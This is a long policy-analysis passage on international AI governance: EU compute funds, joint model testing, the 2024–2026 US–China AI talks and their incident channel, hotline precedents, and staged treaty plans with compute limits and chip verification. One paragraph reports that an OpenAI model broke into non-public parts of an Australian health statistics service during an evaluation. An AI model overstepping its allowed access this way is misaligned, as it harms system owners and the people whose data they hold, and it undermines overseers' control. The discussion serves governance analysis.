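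The EU has funded parts of the idea. In February 2025 the Commission announced a plan for a €20 billion fund for very large computing centres and compared the partnership behind them to a CERN for AI. That November it launched RAISE, a pilot that pools computing power, data and researchers for AI in science. RAISE started with €107 million, less than half a percent of what the think tank wanted for its institution.

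Neither programme is yet much like CERN, where scientists from many countries design and share one machine that none of them could have built alone. The computing centres would serve companies and researchers working on separate projects. They are also a fairly weak test of the argument for joint projects, because EU members already share an AI law. A US-led project in which allies develop the most capable AI together would be a far larger commitment.

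### Which fields suit joint projects

*Moving beyond competition*, by Turobov, Coyle and Harding of the University of Cambridge, recommends five fields for international cooperation on AI: agriculture, education, cybersecurity, environmental monitoring and healthcare. It argues that governments can make progress in these fields without first agreeing on broad principles, and then extend what works to harder subjects. The researchers looked for promising fields in 714 policy documents dating from 2016 to March 2024, from the UN (63), NATO (145), the World Trade Organization (143) and the OECD (363). They used ChatGPT to help identify themes, reviewed the results by hand and mapped how the themes connect.

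The list is sensible, but the evidence for it is indirect. International organisations usually write favourably about cooperation, so similar language in their documents is weak evidence of whether governments will share money or data. Half of the documents come from the OECD, and only 29 percent come from the two organisations that China belongs to. Comparing past projects that succeeded with ones that failed would have provided better evidence.

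The five fields also suit different purposes. Environmental monitoring needs little personal data and threatens few companies, so it is a good choice for governments that want results soon. Healthcare would be slower but would force regulators to deal with privacy and safety. Cybersecurity differs from the other fields because, although every country suffers from attacks, a tool that finds weaknesses in software can help attackers as well as defenders.

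### Secrecy, unequal shares and private models

Secrecy is also a serious problem for joint testing. If ten institutes hold the prompts that make a model help with a biological weapon, a leak from any one of them exposes the prompts. UK AISI summarises the Canadian institute's approach as being open about a test's purpose and method while withholding dangerous details. Institutes can also debug their methods together on harmless tasks, then run the sensitive tests separately. This protects the secrets, but a team that never sees the others' sensitive transcripts can't find errors in them like the one in Singapore's maths score. For the most dangerous tests, two or three institutes with good security may work better than ten.

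Contributions are bound to be unequal, since few members have many engineers or much computing power. CERN charges its members according to national income, and the space station's partners mostly contribute equipment and services. In the language exercise, members provided native speakers, whom Singapore would otherwise have had to find and hire. Unequal shares become a problem mainly when one member supplies something nobody else can replace. The two 2025 exercises went ahead without the United States because the models were available elsewhere. Joint tests of unreleased American models would be more vulnerable to a change of policy in Washington.

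Private companies also hold most of the leading models. CERN and the space station had no such competition, but the genome project did. Celera, founded in 1998, planned to finish first and sell access to its data. The public laboratories sped up, and both sides announced draft genomes in June 2000. The public version was still worth having because anyone could use it for free. A publicly funded AI project could likewise be useful without beating the companies if it worked on what they neglect.

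That answer doesn't help with testing, because the models being tested belong to the companies. The American order of June 2026 invites developers to give the US government early access to their models, but it gives the other nine members no right to that access. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand access to general-purpose models on the EU market to evaluate them. Most of the other members have to ask the companies for access.

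## Steps between the United States and China

China isn't a member of the network of testing institutes. It deals with the United States on AI mainly at summits and, since September 2026, in trade talks. So far the two governments have promised to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, started a dialogue and agreed to set up a line for warning each other about AI accidents. They did this without shared risk classes, and they don't agree on what to call the technology.

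### From Geneva to Shenzhen

| Date | Place | What the two governments agreed |
|---|---|---|
| 14 May 2024 | Geneva | Nothing; officials exchanged views on AI risks |
| 16 November 2024 | Lima | Humans keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| May 2026 | Beijing | To hold talks between the governments on AI |
| 20 September 2026 | New York | Nothing published; first round of those talks |
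| 23–25 September 2026 | Washington | A regular dialogue, another round by or in November, and a channel for AI incidents |
| 19 November 2026 | Shenzhen | Humans take part in major military decisions, by the American account |

At Geneva, American officials raised China's misuse of AI, and Chinese officials objected to American restrictions on their industry. Three weeks later, *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl 2024) proposed the kind of line that the two governments agreed on in 2026. President Biden and Xi Jinping made the nuclear statement in Lima in November 2024, and both governments published it.

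Then the talks lapsed for about a year and a half. In the Los Angeles Times report *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, recalls that he urged Trump's incoming team to continue them but found it uninterested. By May 2026 the debut of Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model, had alarmed officials in both capitals, and they were exploring an emergency channel before Trump travelled to Beijing. The earlier steps therefore did little to bring about the later ones, although the 2024 talks may have given officials an agenda to return to. As with the ozone hole, new evidence of danger seems to have moved governments more than accumulated trust did.

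Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The first round was part of a trade meeting, and Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called it the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations. Vice-Premier He Lifeng met Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer in New York, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). All three work on economic policy. MacCarthy and Schonander had advised sending technical experts as well, but if any attended, neither government has named them.

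### Two accounts of each agreement

After the Washington summit, each government published its own text. The American text is the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the relevant passages of both. The passages match closely but differ in three ways.

The White House wrote that the countries had "established" a dialogue, while China's State Council wrote that they had agreed to establish one. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", and the State Council promised it "in November 2026". The American text also uses the term "SI", for "super intelligence", which is Trump's preferred name for AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use this name. The Chinese text uses "AI" throughout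 the passage.

The difference in names could affect what the agreement covers. If SI is another word for AI, the two texts describe the same channel. But if American officials come to use SI only for the most advanced systems, an error by an ordinary targeting program would count as an incident under the Chinese text but not under the American one.

The accounts of the Shenzhen meeting differ more. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview, he said more narrowly that no major military operation should start without a human being involved. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), in the Chinese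 foreign ministry's account Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control and Trump called for cooperation, but the account describes no specific safety mechanism.

Unlike the Lima statement, the military understanding is therefore known only from one government's account. Xi may well have agreed to it, since Chinese officials often say AI must stay under human control. But China could easily drop a promise it has never published. More than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the understanding would work, as Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

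It is unclear whether the November round took place. By 17 November the governments had not announced a date for it, and no report of a separate meeting seems to have appeared by early December. Bessent had said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, so the two sides may count their leaders' conversation there as the round. They may also have met privately or not held the round in November.

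Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. The main unfinished business is tariff cuts and the future of a trade truce. A description of how the incident channel works would be an obvious addition, but there is no sign that either government has promised one.

### The incident channel, piece by piece

A warning is useful only if the sender knows when to send it, the right person receives it, and that person knows what to do. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) compares what officials have said about each condition.

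| Question | Public | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as an incident? | A serious incident involving the sender's own models, according to Bessent | Any threshold or list; whether military systems and near misses count |
| Who sends and receives the alert? | The two governments | Which offices, at what hours, in which language |
| How fast? | "Swiftly" | A time limit |
| What does the receiver do? | Nothing | Whether it must reply, hold back from retaliating or ask for evidence |

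In an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which EconoTimes summarises, Christopher LaRoche argues that the United States and China have no common criteria for deciding which incidents to report, and haven't agreed on what the country that receives a report should do. LaRoche considers these gaps dangerous because one country could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If the service had been Chinese, this would have been a fairly clear case for the channel, because an American model would have broken into a Chinese government system.

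The other event is harder to classify because no model escaped or broke into anything. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) relays a CNN report that an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to write an intelligence report that spring. The intelligence report wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the US military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. China would probably want to know about such a mistake more than about most computer intrusions, but to report it, the United States would have to admit how close it had come to using force.

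Looking up who is on duty would also take time, and some incidents would leave very little. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports that American and Chinese security experts in an unofficial dialogue warn that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, a government might have minutes to decide whether the other country had attacked it.

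Even a prompt warning could be a lie. Suppose China finds an American AI agent in its power grid and considers an accident and an attack equally likely. Suppose also that the United States would send a warning after 90 percent of accidents, but would falsely report an accident after 30 percent of attacks (all figures are invented). If a warning arrives, the probability of an attack falls from 50 percent to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.9), or 25 percent. If no warning arrives, it rises to 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.1), or about 88 percent, so silence can be more alarming once a channel for warnings exists.

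Suppose American companies report accidents so slowly that Washington can warn China in time after only 30 percent of them. A warning is then as likely after an attack as after an accident, so it doesn't help China tell which one occurred.

This supports the main point of *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026). Governments own their nuclear weapons and know what happens to them, but companies run the most advanced AI models. Some recent intrusions came to light only because the companies reported them. Al-Sayed concludes that a channel is pointless unless the state also regulates AI companies and holds them to account. That is too strong, because a government that does hear of an accident can still pass on a warning. But a channel can hardly be reliable without rules that make companies report to their own government. Either country could adopt such rules on its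 own, for example by requiring developers to report within hours any intrusion into a foreign system.

### What the Moscow hotline did without

The usual comparison is with the hotline between Washington and Moscow. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American officials needed almost twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The two governments signed a short memorandum in June 1963 to set up the hotline, and it opened that August as a teleprinter link rather than a telephone. The cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a backup radio link through Tangier. Each side wrote in its own language, and operators sent test messages around the clock.

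The memorandum covered the equipment in detail and required prompt delivery to the head of government. It reserved the line for emergencies but did not define an emergency or specify how the receiver should respond. The two countries added criteria in 1971, when they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. The country that owned the weapon also had to try to make it harmless. A 1987 agreement created Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which exchange notifications about arms treaties at any hour, as Al-Sayed describes.

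The hotline therefore came eight years before the kind of shared criteria that LaRoche finds missing for AI, so such criteria are an enabling step and not a prerequisite. Leaving reportable incidents undefined also had an advantage, because the two sides could use the hotline for events that a list would probably have left out. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American planes were flying to the area only to investigate.

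Criteria for when to raise an alert matter even more for AI than they did for the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow. The hotline connected two leaders who could recognise an emergency. An AI alert may have to start with an engineer who notices something odd in a log, and that engineer needs to know whether to call the government.

The United States and China have had more trouble getting calls answered than setting up hotlines. The two countries agreed on a leaders' hotline in 1998 and a defence telephone link in 2008. When an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter in 2001, Chinese officials didn't answer the US ambassador's calls for hours. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. A new line won't help if either government treats answering as a concession.

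Regular use is the most practical way to keep a crisis channel reliable. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a set of recommendations published as a newsletter, proposes a voluntary channel limited to technical information about incidents. Officials would keep it working through routine exchanges outside emergencies. Someone who speaks to the same counterpart every week is more likely to get an answer during a crisis, and operators who already know that the other side's office is slow will read less into its silence.

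The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, has a more ambitious plan. Its *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* calls for shared definitions, routine information sharing, notification procedures and a joint review after each incident. The 1963 precedent suggests that the governments could open a line like Logogram's first and add the parts of the IAPS plan later. But waiting eight years for criteria would be risky with AI because its capabilities change so quickly.

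The two countries may also have two lines of communication for crises. China's foreign ministry said in September that the two militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The governments have not explained which line an officer should use if a military AI system causes a crisis.

### Steps that need little trust, and steps that need terms or disclosure

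| Step | What a government gives up | What it needs | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular talks | Staff time | Little trust | One round held, the next unconfirmed |
| Named contacts and test messages | Staff time | Little trust | Nothing public |
| Human control of nuclear launches | Nothing it is known to have planned | Little trust | Both governments stated it in 2024 |
| Humans in major military operations | Possibly speed | Agreed meanings of "major" and "involved" | American account only |
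| List of reportable incidents | The choice to keep quiet | Agreed terms | Nothing public |
| Exchange of testing methods | Some knowledge of its own weaknesses | Agreed terms, some disclosure | Bessent expects it |
| Exchange of test results | Its own and its companies' secrets | Full disclosure | Not on the known agenda |

The nuclear statement needed little trust because neither country depends on the other keeping it. The United States had already promised in 2022 to keep a human "in the loop" for nuclear decisions, and Xi has no obvious reason to give that power to a machine. Keeping an easy promise like this one gives little evidence of how either government would behave when a promise required a sacrifice.

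The Shenzhen understanding could restrict militaries more, depending on how its wording is interpreted. Some ships already have defences that can fire at incoming missiles without a person's approval. A rule about starting major operations would probably allow these defences, but a rule about "any military decisions" probably would not. There is also no agreed minimum for human involvement. A commander who spends an hour examining one target and a commander who approves forty in the same time both count as involved.

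Human involvement may not prevent the most likely mistakes either. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that AI can amplify decision-makers' blind spots, speed up escalation and overload leaders with information during a crisis. In the ship incident, for example, a human analyst ran the model and humans prepared the interception, so the United States would have been keeping the Shenzhen promise throughout. A rule requiring someone to confirm an AI-generated claim from an independent source before force is used would have addressed that mistake more directly.

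The unofficial dialogue between security experts has produced firmer proposals. The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* lists a hotline and redlines around nuclear systems and human control over consequential cyberattacks. A redline on interfering with nuclear command networks would be worth more than the 2024 statement, because it would restrict what each side does to the other. It would also need more trust, since both countries' intelligence services presumably want to know what is on those networks.

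Exchanging test methods is the first step on the agenda that requires disclosure. On 10 November, Bessent said the United States expected to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary of the September agreement didn't mention such an exchange.

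Such an exchange could begin with general questions, such as how many times a laboratory should repeat a hacking test. Much of this is already public in the testing network's guidance, so discussing it would reveal little. Harder topics would be which dangers each country tests for and what result would stop a release. The two sides would need comparable tests before they could interpret each other's answers, and even three friendly governments did not have comparable tests at first. The prompts and transcripts would be the most useful material for testers, but also for attackers.

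Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, suggests that the two countries start by sharing limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, and warns that distrust could slow even that. The US government also can't share everything it might want to, because developers give it early access to models voluntarily and might stop if their test results reached the Chinese government.

Former American officials offer a different reason to talk, which is that the dialogue gives Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). This is a good answer to Americans who regard any talks as a favour to China. But Chinese officials can read it too, and it gives them a reason to disclose as little as possible.

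### Where each government wants the path to lead

Xi's call for coordination in Shenzhen fits a broader Chinese position. In September a foreign ministry spokesperson said the UN should be the main channel for governing AI, with talks between China and the United States alongside it, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) reports that Foreign Minister Wang Yi said in October that the two countries should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards". China has also founded its own organisation for cooperation on AI.

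Trump told the other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. In September, when he and Xi agreed on the alert system, Trump had also said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. The alert system is compatible with both positions, which is probably one reason the two leaders could agree on it. A plan whose later stages led to general rules would divide them.

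Bessent's position is between these two. He argues that the countries can compete and still prevent misunderstandings if they have "no illusions" about their differences. In the CNBC interview he also called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers use. His argument supports a warning line, which would not reduce that lead, more strongly than it supports exchanging test methods. A country that relies on its lead for protection has good reason to say little about what its models can do.

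### Chip controls in the same week

On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new measures cover chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Bessent said that Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy with a licence and that Chinese buyers were ordering few of them.

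The meeting went ahead despite the controls, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes it as warm. The controls evidently didn't block the steps that need little trust, but they could still damage the talks later. China has broken off talks about a shared danger over an unrelated dispute before, when it suspended nuclear arms control talks in July 2024 because of American arms sales to Taiwan. In *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), analysts told CNA that the chip curbs and an unfinished tariff deal would test the improved relationship.

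Controls also make disclosure riskier for China. A detailed report on how a Chinese developer trained and tested a model might reveal how much computing power the developer used and where it rented the chips, which could help American officials close another gap in the controls. In July, Chinese commentators told Asia Times that more curbs would push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency, much as they had said about earlier restrictions. If they are right, any later agreement that relies on checks built into American chips would cover less of China's computing power.

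George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, sees an advantage in starting with farm trade, which is easier than AI or chips and could build mutual trust. That might improve the mood, but China can keep its promise to buy soybeans without showing whether it would warn Washington about an AI model that was out of control. Trust built through farm trade may not carry over to AI, where the temptation to keep quiet about a problem is much greater.

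A trade dispute can easily spread to AI, because the AI dialogue began inside the trade consultations. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. If the two governments fail to extend it and stop meeting, the AI talks could stop too. The governments could reduce that risk by giving the incident channel its own staff and schedule, which wouldn't require agreement on tariffs or chips.

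## Staged plans for binding limits on frontier AI

No agreement between the United States and China so far limits what AI either country may build. Several groups of researchers have drawn up plans that end in enforceable limits, such as a ban on training very large models or a refusal to sell chips to countries without safety rules. A government can't enforce such rules until it can find the computers, check what they are being used for and compel their owners to cooperate. Much of the early work in these plans goes into acquiring those abilities.

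### Why the limits count operations

The most specific plans limit how much computation goes into training a model rather than what the model can do, because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two numbers. Developers can estimate the total in advance. A common rule of thumb multiplies the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text, and then by six. By this rule, training a model with 500 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens would take 6 × 500 billion × 30 trillion, or 9 × 10²⁵, operations.

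That is just short of 10²⁶ operations, the level at which President Biden's 2023 order on AI required American developers to report to the government. OpenAI's GPT-4 took about a fifth of 10²⁶ operations to train. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) treats 10²⁶ as an emerging international standard, but the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk from 10²⁵ operations.

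A compute threshold doesn't show that a model is dangerous, but it picks out the few companies that a regulator should question and exempts everyone else. If an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, a company with 100,000 of them could reach 10²⁶ operations in under twelve days, while a university with 100 would need more than thirty years.

### Belfield's four institutions

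Belfield, then at the University of Cambridge, modelled four institutions partly on the rules for nuclear energy. The comparison is based on scarcity, because advanced chips, like enriched uranium, are expensive and hard to make, and only a few companies can make the chips.

The path starts with domestic rules that require a company to tell its government before it begins a training run above the threshold. Later the company must also argue in writing that the run is acceptably safe, as operators of nuclear plants do, and eventually it may need permission to begin. In the next phase, the government sets standards for protecting the model from theft. RAND, an American research institute, defines five levels of such security, and in 2024 no company met the third, which would probably stop criminal gangs. Then large data centres start to report how their chips are used. An auditor might check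 these reports by sending coded challenges to randomly chosen chips, since a chip running undeclared training would respond late. In the final phase, a regulator uses independent tests to decide whether the company may release the model.

Belfield puts approval before audits. Approval can be introduced without data centre reports, but enforcing it requires them, because a company that planned to break the rules wouldn't announce its training run.

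The international agency would grow out of national testing institutes. These institutes test the newest models, then agree on methods and build secure ways to share results. At AI summits, governments turn those methods into safeguards, such as the level of risk at which a company must take extra precautions. The agency has nothing to monitor until governments set these safeguards. It would first compare what companies published with what they did, then check chips remotely, and finally send inspectors to the largest data centres. Like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), it would also help members get access to the technology, which gives countries without frontier developers a reason to join.

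The chip agreement begins with a registry in which every advanced chip gets an identity number and companies report each transfer. Belfield thinks reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would be enough to start. Next, members hold the last registered owner of a missing chip responsible for it, and auditors check samples. In the third phase, manufacturers build controls into the chips. These could estimate a chip's location from how quickly it responds to a signal, or disable the chip unless it receives a fresh licence. Finally, members refuse to export large quantities of advanced chips to any country that the agency hasn't found compliant. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) similarly makes exports of nuclear material depend on IAEA safeguards.

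This last phase can't begin until the agency can certify countries, and inspectors would have a much easier job if the chips already had identity numbers and built-in controls. The agency and the chip agreement therefore depend on each other in their later phases. The registry is a stand-alone step, because it would help officials catch smugglers under existing export controls even if no agency ever opened.

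The development project would bring together the United States, its allies and the leading companies. They would agree on funding and order the next generation of chips in advance, then build one cluster and train one model under strict security. If that went well, they would pay for a larger cluster, and chipmakers would sell their best chips to the project first, or only to the project, so that private frontier work moved into it. Finally, the project would open itself to checks by rivals such as China, which would remain outside it. In Belfield's judgement, this arrangement ranks above purely private and purely national projects on five of seven criteria, including safety and legitimacy, but last on feasibility. It would also reduce the number of frontier developers from about four to perhaps one.

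### What has changed since September 2024

Belfield assumed that domestic regulation had begun and would deepen. In the United States it has mostly gone backwards. President Trump revoked Biden's order, and the June 2026 order relies on voluntary access to models. California passed a law in September 2025 that uses the 10²⁶ figure, but it requires safety plans and incident reports, not approval. The EU has kept its binding rules.

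The testing institutes carried out the agency's opening phases through joint tests and guidance, but the summits have not produced the safeguards that were supposed to come next. Governments had hoped to have proposals on risk thresholds ready for the Paris summit in February 2025, but the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign even the summit's general statement.

US chip export policy has become less predictable. In 2024 the United States was trying to cut China off from advanced chips altogether, and Belfield expected the controls to tighten steadily. The United States now licenses some sales to China while tightening other controls. This weakens the plan's main incentive, because a country that can get chips through a trade deal has less reason to accept safety inspections in exchange for them.

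The United States and China already have a bilateral dialogue on AI, although the American government has no power to approve training runs at home. Belfield had expected an agency of American allies without China, and left agreements with rivals until last.

### A treaty to stop superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, wants governments to halt frontier development rather than manage it. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody knows how to ensure that an AI far smarter than people is safe, so nobody should build one yet, even under a regulator or in a joint project. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only those two countries paused, others might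 catch up in a couple of years.

They draft a full treaty and sketch six stages, which they call a hypothetical scenario and not a recommendation:

1. The United States and China declare certain uses of AI off limits and promise not to strike first with AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Both start to track chips and fund research on verification.
2. They open secure channels, warn each other of major training runs, and exchange confidential yearly accounts of their most consequential systems, including where the data centres are.
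3. They negotiate limits and test ways to check how chips are being used.
4. The treaty takes effect.
5. Researchers use the time to work on making superintelligence safe and on problems such as unemployment and concentrated power.
6. Governments allow superintelligence under common safeguards.

The yearly accounts in the second stage matter most for the later stages because they give each side a list to compare with its own intelligence before it has to rely on the other's word. The stages needn't happen in order, though. Washington and Beijing have agreed on a channel for AI incidents, which belongs to the second stage, but haven't announced the first stage's promise about cyberattacks.

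Under the treaty, nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer needs written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors and may use only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs are unrestricted. The ban starts at a hundredth of the reporting threshold in Biden's order. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had passed the treaty's limit by mid-2025. They chose a low limit because better methods will get more out of the same computation, and because they consider a limit that is too high far more dangerous than one that is too low.

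To allow compliance checks, each country would move every cluster larger than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, into declared facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. The suggested deadlines for moving clusters depend on how fast a cluster could break the limit.

| H100 chips in the cluster | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Deadline to register |
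|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

(The treaty text is stricter about the smallest clusters and allows 120 days for all of them.)

The largest clusters are the easiest to find, because each H100 chip draws 700 watts and satellites can spot a big data centre's power lines and waste heat. To find smaller ones, officials would rely on sales records, inspections, informers and sting operations. This would be hard in some places, since Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

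The treaty also bans research that would make frontier models more capable, and it lets members act against violators with sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes. A country that leaves must give a year's notice and surrender its large clusters. These penalties are credible against a small state, but it is hard to imagine the United States or China surrendering its data centres or bombing the other's. The treaty would therefore last between the two main parties only as long as both wanted it.

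### A general convention first, and limits later

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), published by the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, proposes a plan that starts with broad membership. Governments would first sign a convention on shared goals: spreading AI's benefits, reducing its global risks and making legitimate decisions about its future. Separate protocols would then add duties subject by subject. Governments would negotiate the safety protocol early, because the harm could be enormous and come soon, and every country has an interest in preventing it. A core group of countries could adopt that protocol before the others do.

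The safety protocol sorts AI systems into four tiers. Systems that pose negligible global risk face no common rules, and those that pose manageable risk need a licence. Only a joint international laboratory may develop systems in the third tier, and nobody may develop those in the fourth until better safeguards exist. A political council decides how much risk is tolerable, and a scientific commission estimates how much a given system poses. For comparison, Cass-Beggs and colleagues cite the usual requirement that a nuclear plant have less than a one-in-10,000 chance of severe core damage each year.

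Nobody can yet calculate such a number for an AI model, and Cass-Beggs and colleagues ask whether it is possible for a technology without precedent. Until someone can, the commission would have to use substitutes such as training compute. The laboratory also has to exist before the third tier can be anything other than a ban, because only the laboratory may build systems in that tier.

A general convention is quick to sign because it commits governments to little, so the plan leaves most new institutions to the protocols. But the ozone and climate treaties both began with general conventions and had very different results, so a convention at best makes later agreements easier to reach. A few governments with frontier developers could agree on a safety protocol without one.

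Researchers from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the University of Cambridge led work on *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report from the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. It recommends a UN platform, mandated by the General Assembly, to set standards, share warnings and gradually create obligations through conventions. Countries would also agree on procedures for suspending a dangerous experiment or stopping the use of a model in an emergency.

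The report reads more like a list of 27 or so useful mechanisms than a sequence, and it sets no threshold for training. It also condemns export controls, which Belfield's plan relies on. It notes that international rules take years to write while AI changes in weeks or months, which is a problem for a plan that depends on UN conventions. The divided UN vote on AI in late 2026 suggests that binding duties would take even longer.

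### The plans side by side

| | Allied institutions (Belfield) | Superintelligence treaty | Framework convention | UN platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts | United States and allies | United States and China | As many states as possible, perhaps a core group for safety | UN members |
| Early steps | Domestic rules, model tests | Joint declaration, chip tracking | Shared goals and procedures | Shared monitoring and standards |
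| Knowledge of chips | Registry, then audits | Full inventory and relocation | Monitoring of computing facilities | Companies share information on computing resources |
| Verification | Remote checks, then inspections | Inspectors on site, plus national intelligence | An agency monitors states and firms | Compliance reviews |
| Binding limit | No advanced chips for countries without certified rules | No training above 10²⁴ operations | Licences, a joint laboratory or a ban, by risk | Left to later conventions |
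| Who builds the most capable AI | The allied project | Nobody, until it is safe | The joint laboratory, if the risk is tolerable | Not specified |

All four plans require a way to check compliance and governments that have power over their own companies. In three of them, limits also depend on knowing where the computing power is. The UN platform calls only for companies to report on it, which may be enough for a plan without a numerical limit.

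Domestic authority is easy to overlook because only Belfield makes it the first institution. A government may need new laws to enforce a treaty it has signed. After the United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress had to pass a law in 1998 to make the convention's rules binding on American companies. An American president who signed an AI treaty today would likewise need new legal powers to move privately owned chips into monitored buildings, and might have to compensate the owners.

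The plans disagree most about when to involve China. Belfield leaves it until last because a rival inside the project could steal the models. Scher and colleagues include it from the start because a limit that binds only one of the two leading countries doesn't stop the race. Each order suits its plan's goal, since allies can improve their security and testing without China but need it to halt frontier AI.

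A deeper disagreement is about whether even a careful developer can build such systems safely. If a well-guarded project can make them safe through testing, it makes sense to build the project and negotiate with rivals from a position of strength. If it can't, an allied lead only determines who causes the disaster. Evidence on diplomacy can't settle this, because the answer depends on how hard it is technically to make the systems safe.

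### How long nuclear safeguards took

| Date | Step | Years since 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | The IAEA opens | 12 |
| Around 1960 | First safeguards, for research and small power reactors | About 15 |
| 1970 | The NPT takes effect | 25 |
| Early 1970s | Model agreement on inspections | About 27 |
| 1997 | Model agreement on wider access, to help find undeclared sites | 52 |

The nuclear case supports starting with modest safeguards. The IAEA's early rules covered little, but the agency now monitors more than 700 declared facilities, and over 90 percent of UN members belong to it. Inspectors gained experience, and governments got used to their visits.

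Five countries had tested nuclear weapons before the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) took effect, and four more have acquired them outside it. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea withdrew. Inspectors got wider powers only after the discovery in 1991 that Iraq, an NPT member, had run a secret weapons programme. The world could survive these failures, but Scher and colleagues argue that it might not survive a single failure with superintelligence, so they can't accept safeguards that are improved in response to violations.

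Countries can agree on arms limits faster when there are few parties and the objects being limited are large, as battleships and big data centres are. Five naval powers negotiated the Washington Naval Treaty in about three months and signed it in February 1922, and it required some of them to scrap dozens of warships. However, the treaty had no inspectors, and Japan withdrew in the 1930s.

### If AI moves faster than the stages

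Belfield expects the institutions to take years or decades, which may be too slow. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third every year. Belfield counts thirteen years from the IAEA's founding to its model agreement on inspections. Over thirteen years at that rate, the computation required would fall by a factor of about 1.6 million (3¹³). A capability that took 10²⁶ operations when an AI agency opened would take about 6 × 10¹⁹ by the time its inspectors were ready, which sixteen H100s could perform in little more than an hour. The trend probably won't hold for that long, but inspectors would be far too late even if progress were much slower.

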